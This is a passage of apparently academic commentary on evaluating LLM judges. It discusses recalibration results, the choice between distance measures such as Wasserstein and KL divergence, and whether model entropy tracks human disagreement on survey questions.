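They also compared their method with recalibrated judges. The original judge's average distance was 0.565. The best recalibration of its outputs lowered it to 0.377, and the new method lowered it to 0.352, so recalibration alone achieved 88% of the total improvement. The main table has no input-blind baseline, so it doesn't show how much of that 88% came from learning how often people give each score overall.

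The choice of distance is unsettled. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), which recalibrates frozen judges with a small set of human ratings, notes that related work uses mean error, KL divergence or Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance). *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses Wasserstein distance rather than KL divergence because KL divergence is asymmetric and breaks down when the distributions don't overlap. However, the paper compares the distribution of estimated quality over all items, not the ratings of each item. A judge that swapped the best and worst answers could get a perfect score on this comparison, so a measure of agreement on individual items is also needed.

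A model's uncertainty can also track which questions people disagree on even when the model predicts their answers poorly. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten models 2,998 survey questions. Several entropy measures had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement for every model. But the models chose the most popular human answer 27% to 43% of the time, against 27% by chance, and ranked the options almost at random. Part of the correlation may come from the number of options, since more options allow higher entropy for both people and models. Dividing each entropy by its maximum would test this.

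Moore and colleagues also describe a correlation between uncertainty and correct answers as a simple measure of calibration, but it measures only ranking.
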